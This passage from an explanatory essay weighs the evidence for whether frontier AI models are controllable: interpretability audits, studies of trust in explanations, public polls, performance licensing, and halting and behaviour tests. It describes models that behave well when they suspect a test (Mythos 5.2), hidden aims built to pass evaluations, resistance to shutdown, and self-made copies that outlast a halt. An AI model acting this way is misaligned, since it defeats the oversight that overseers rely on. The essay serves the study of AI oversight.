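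According to the paper, current methods fail two critical requirements. They can't automatically find the relevant circuits in large models, and they can't translate circuits faithfully into the field's concepts with a measure of how much of the model's behaviour the translation covers. At the hospital, auditors who search by hand might miss a circuit, and a doctor who hears that "the model ignores insurance" wouldn't know whether that describes 70% of its behaviour or 99%.

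Cryptography can't fix either failure, because it authenticates numbers, not people's interpretations of them. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, warn of "explanation theater", compelling stories about a model that fail under scrutiny. A valid proof that the underlying numbers are authentic might make such a story more convincing to a regulator without making it any truer.

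### What anyone can check on open-weight models

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems because anyone can download them. A researcher can hash the file, run the model on any prompt, read its activations and plant as many flaws as the computing budget allows. Anyone can also recompute Sable's commitment from the public weights, so a customer using an open model on someone else's servers could check the host's proofs without relying on the host's claim about which model they describe.

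Outsiders already use this freedom to test claims about interpretability without needing a company's permission. Mahale could run thousands of variations because GPT-2's weights are public. For the same reason, an independent researcher could repeat part of Goodfire's neuron analysis on 23 open models.

These checks don't prove that what outsiders are shown about closed models is true. A tool can work on one model and fail on another from the same company, as one of the rhyme experiments on Claude showed. A closed model may also have been trained in ways that no open model has, and may run with hidden instructions and filters. Even when a model's weights are public, its training data may not be, and using the training data was the quickest way to find the planted aim in Anthropic's auditing game.

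Open models are still a good place to test inspectors before a company gives them scarce time with a closed one, but the results from open and closed models can't simply be added together. If inspectors found all 300 planted flaws in open models and all 20 in a closed model, the closed model's results alone would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%. Combining the results to claim a miss rate of 1% would mean assuming that the tool works equally well on both, and testing that assumption requires access to the closed model.

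## Should regulators and the public rely on this evidence, or on something else?

Even if a company could prove that a reading came from the model it sells, and that the tool behind it seldom misses anything, people would still have to use the reading well. A regulator would weigh it against other evidence, while most members of the public would receive it as a few plain sentences about what the model was "thinking". Researchers have tested how such explanations affect readers, and the results are mostly discouraging.

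### Higher trust or better trust?

People tend to trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mainly of systems other than chatbots, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. The square of 0.20 is 0.04, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

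That correlation doesn't show whether people trusted the right systems. To find out, researchers need to show people both right and wrong answers and count how often they accept each. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, giving 308 people hard factual questions and answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

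| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers starts out high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, but more so when it was right. Links alone made people agree with Theta more when it was right and less when it was wrong, even though people opened a link only about 28% of the time. Unlike an explanation, a link gives readers something outside the chatbot to check.

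Written reasoning did somewhat better in a smaller experiment. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked groups of 25 people to judge a model's answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. People who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of the right ones and the same 54% of the wrong ones. The abstract claims that reasoning raises acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in these figures it raised acceptance only of correct answers.

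A group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted only 47% of the wrong ones. This is the study's most promising result, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether the explanations helped people understand how the model had reached its answer. Readers said yes for 57% of the reasoning traces and 83% of the explanations that a different model wrote afterwards, with no information about how the first model had reached its answer. This should worry anyone who plans to publish the descriptions that a natural language autoencoder writes, because readers may find a fluent account more enlightening than an accurate one.

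Readers are also bad at noticing what an account leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of model reasoning about a moral question. The researchers had damaged most of the pieces by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Readers reported an error in 69% of the pieces with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the undamaged pieces. By the formula for a clean report, a reader who notices nothing wrong should multiply the odds that a step is missing by 0.61 / 0.845, or about 0.72. A reader who starts at even odds should therefore still think there is a 42% chance that a step is missing.

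Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors but hardly changed how much they trusted the model. Their trust mostly followed whether they agreed with its verdict. If a company published only three reassuring descriptions out of 3,000, a confident press release would make the omission harder to spot.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) comes closest to testing published readings of a model's internals. Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support. About half saw a coloured wheel that used the model's activations to predict how empathetic, sycophantic or toxic the chatbot would be. After ten minutes of chat, this group rated their trust in it at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group. But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups designed much the same chatbots.

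Even the evidence for a rise in trust is weak, because the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants did find the wheel helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the wheel that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it, and then received false information. So a reading can give a useful warning, but one case is little evidence that readings generally do.

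Finding out who was right clearly improves people's judgement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

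Readers of a model's "thoughts" are in the second situation, since nobody later tells them what the model was really thinking. A company that publishes such descriptions could partly make up for this by printing beside them the tool's record of finding deliberately planted flaws, where the right answer is known. It could also include the best argument against its own interpretation, and report how many readings it took and how it chose which to publish. These experiments used quiz questions, moral puzzles and chatbot design, so applying their lessons to judging whether a model is safe is a guess. Still, readers who can't catch a wrong answer in an explanation probably can't catch a wrong description of an activation either.

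### Whom the public would rather believe

Most people will therefore depend on someone else's judgement of the evidence, and surveys suggest they have little wish to rely on the companies'. In a Quinnipiac University poll from autumn 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

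The public doesn't have much confidence in government either. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults. About eight in ten wanted the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities in every age group doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use.

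In a survey by Fathom (2025), more people trusted independent experts to govern AI (56%) than trusted technology companies (50%) or the federal government (35%). Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, asked in a survey who should decide how advanced AI develops. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies.

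A June 2026 result suggests that some of these opinions are weakly held. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Of these, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Yet 89% of the same sample wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. People seem much surer that someone other than the company should check than about who that should be.

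Publishing more about how models work might make people feel better informed without making them so. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who say they grasp the basics of AI has risen from 50% to 59% since late 2024. Researchers also tested Americans on 12 statements about AI and found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew.

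### The case for checking performance instead

Competent outsiders could vouch for a model to the public without inspecting its internals. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They accept that looking inside a model can yield useful evidence, but argue against letting that evidence decide whether anyone may use the model.

One proposal is to grant permission for a particular use by a particular organisation, so a hospital might get approval for a model to draft letters but not to diagnose patients. The reason is that AI performs unevenly. In one field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A single verdict on a model would therefore be wrong for some of its uses.

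The second part of the argument is that there is precedent for relying on people without understanding how their brains work. Surgeons may operate once they have passed exams, practised under supervision and joined a register. Patients can sue them, and the authorities can take away their licences. Konrad and colleagues don't discuss drugs, but the argument easily extends to them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

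Their proposed standard, Verification Coverage, has six parts:

1. **Domain coverage:** how much of the system's real use falls within the approved use.
2. **Verifier strength:** whether anyone can check the outputs, and whether the checks still work as the model becomes as capable as its checkers.
3. **Monitoring maturity:** whether there is a statistically valid plan for catching failures after release.
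4. **Accountability clarity:** whether a named party is responsible.
5. **Contestability:** whether people affected by a decision can get reasons and appeal.
6. **Revocation readiness:** whether someone has set, in advance, what would trigger a withdrawal, who would decide and how fast.

Each part scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if it isn't. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

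score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A scan-reading system with excellent accuracy, a named owner and a good appeals process would still score 0 if the hospital had never decided under what conditions to switch the system off. An average would hide that gap. A score of 1 doesn't oblige anyone to approve the system, but a 0 on any required part blocks it until somebody fixes the problem.

This is a demanding rule, and existing institutions rarely meet it. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices that US regulators had approved. Only 62 had documents that included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release, so the rule, applied strictly, would block the other 630. That is a reason to improve the oversight of medical devices, but it also weakens the appeal to precedent. This oversight is meant to be an example of how well societies govern things they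 can't explain, and it mostly lacks one of the six parts.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Patients' expectations can change the result of a drug trial, so researchers give some patients a placebo and hide from everyone involved who got which. An AI model, unlike a drug, may itself suspect that it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 often did, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this.

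Konrad and colleagues recognise this problem and propose using a wider range of independent evaluators, deciding the criteria beforehand and reporting disagreements. These measures would help against a biased or careless evaluator, but less against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because evaluators who watch its behaviour could all see the same good behaviour.

Medical licensing relies on doctors' motives as well as their exam results. A surgeon who operates well under supervision will probably do so next month, because she has a conscience and a reputation, and she doesn't want to go to prison. Everyone involved understands those motives, and regulators can appeal to them by threatening to take away her licence. A model may have no comparable motives. Regulators can threaten the company instead, but that helps only if the company can control the model, which is the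 question at issue.

Licensing can fail even with humans when their motives are hidden. A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients during more than two decades in practice. Shipman was one doctor, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and all of them would share any hidden fault.

Good performance also depends on conditions that testers may not notice. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that accuracy in a controlled evaluation rests on unstated assumptions, such as representative data and inputs that nobody has tampered with, and that these tend to fail together in a crisis. It concludes that ruling out such failures requires certifying a model's reasons. That may be right, but nobody can currently do this for a large model.

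Checking performance also gets harder as models improve. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines how many cases with known answers an auditor needs to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a meaningful check, the number grows at least with the inverse square of the error rate, so when errors fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 100 times as many cases. Asking another AI model to judge the answers doesn't remove the need for these cases, because in the worst case no signal from models can replace known answers.

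Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a model's internals doesn't bring control. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's activations and how well the model's output reflected it. Their argument is fair against anyone who expects to repair models by reading them. But the same finding might encourage an inspector who wants to find problems, because the activations contained a warning that the output often lacked.

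The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They also say that a system should not act on its own in any area where nobody can check what it does. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than most supporters of interpretability have asked for, because it would forbid autonomous use of a model wherever a hidden aim could do serious harm, until somebody could test for hidden aims.

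Their approach works well when mistakes show up quickly, do limited damage and can be undone. A program that checks mathematical proofs will reject a false one regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote it. A lender can reverse a wrong loan refusal once the applicant appeals. In uses like these, a regulator who insisted on reading activations first would delay something useful and learn little. The approach is weakest when an AI company uses a model to help develop its successors, with broad access and no defined task, because one failure might be too large to undo.

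### What each kind of evidence adds

"Controllable" covers four separate claims, and a regulator shouldn't expect one kind of evidence to settle all of them.

| Claim | Model internals | Behaviour tests | Halting tests | Operating records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps to its limits | Can help explain a breach | Find breaches in staged situations | Almost nothing | Show how often staff notice breaches in real use |
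| Operators can stop and correct it | May show whether a fault survived retraining | Show whether it resists in a staged shutdown | Show whether a stop order works, and how fast | Show how past emergencies went |
| It has no hidden aim | Can reveal one, but can't yet rule one out | Weak if the aim includes passing tests | Almost nothing | Weak if the model is waiting for a better chance |
| It behaves the same when unwatched | Let testers suppress its suspicions and compare | Weak alone | Little, if it recognises the drill | Allow a comparison with test results |

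Operating records are the strongest evidence for the first claim, as long as somebody would have noticed a breach. Suppose a model completes a million sessions without a serious breach. At 95% confidence, that rules out a rate above about three per million, but a service that handles 100 million sessions a day could still have 300 serious breaches daily. The calculation also assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, which may no longer hold once the company gives the model new tools or more authority. The company usually holds the logs, so outsiders need the same kind of access to check a record as to check any other finding.

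In a halting test, an outsider orders a stop without warning and times how long the last copy of the model takes to shut down. Such a test might have exposed the confusion that slowed OpenAI's response to its September breach. If the company cuts the power or the network connection, the test has the rare advantage of not depending on the model's cooperation, so the model's motives hardly matter. But the test only covers copies on machines the company controls, and any copies the model had already made elsewhere would keep running.

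Behaviour tests are cheap and easy for outsiders to repeat, and they have found most of the known faults. They are more useful when combined with the other evidence. If a model breaks rules in 1% of tests and 1% of comparable real sessions, the tests are probably a good guide to how it behaves in real use. If it breaks them in 5% of real sessions instead, testers should find out why. One of the few ways to do so is to edit the activations that represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and check whether it then breaks more rules.

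Only the claim about hidden aims depends mainly on evidence from internals, and the tools still miss too much for a clean result to be strong evidence that a model has none. A regulator can avoid relying on that claim by limiting what the model is allowed to do. A model that drafts replies for a person to approve can do only modest harm even if it has a hidden aim, so evidence about its limits and its off switch may be enough. A model with free access to a company's training systems could do far more harm, and a regulator could not tell from a long clean record or a successful shutdown drill whether it has a hidden aim.
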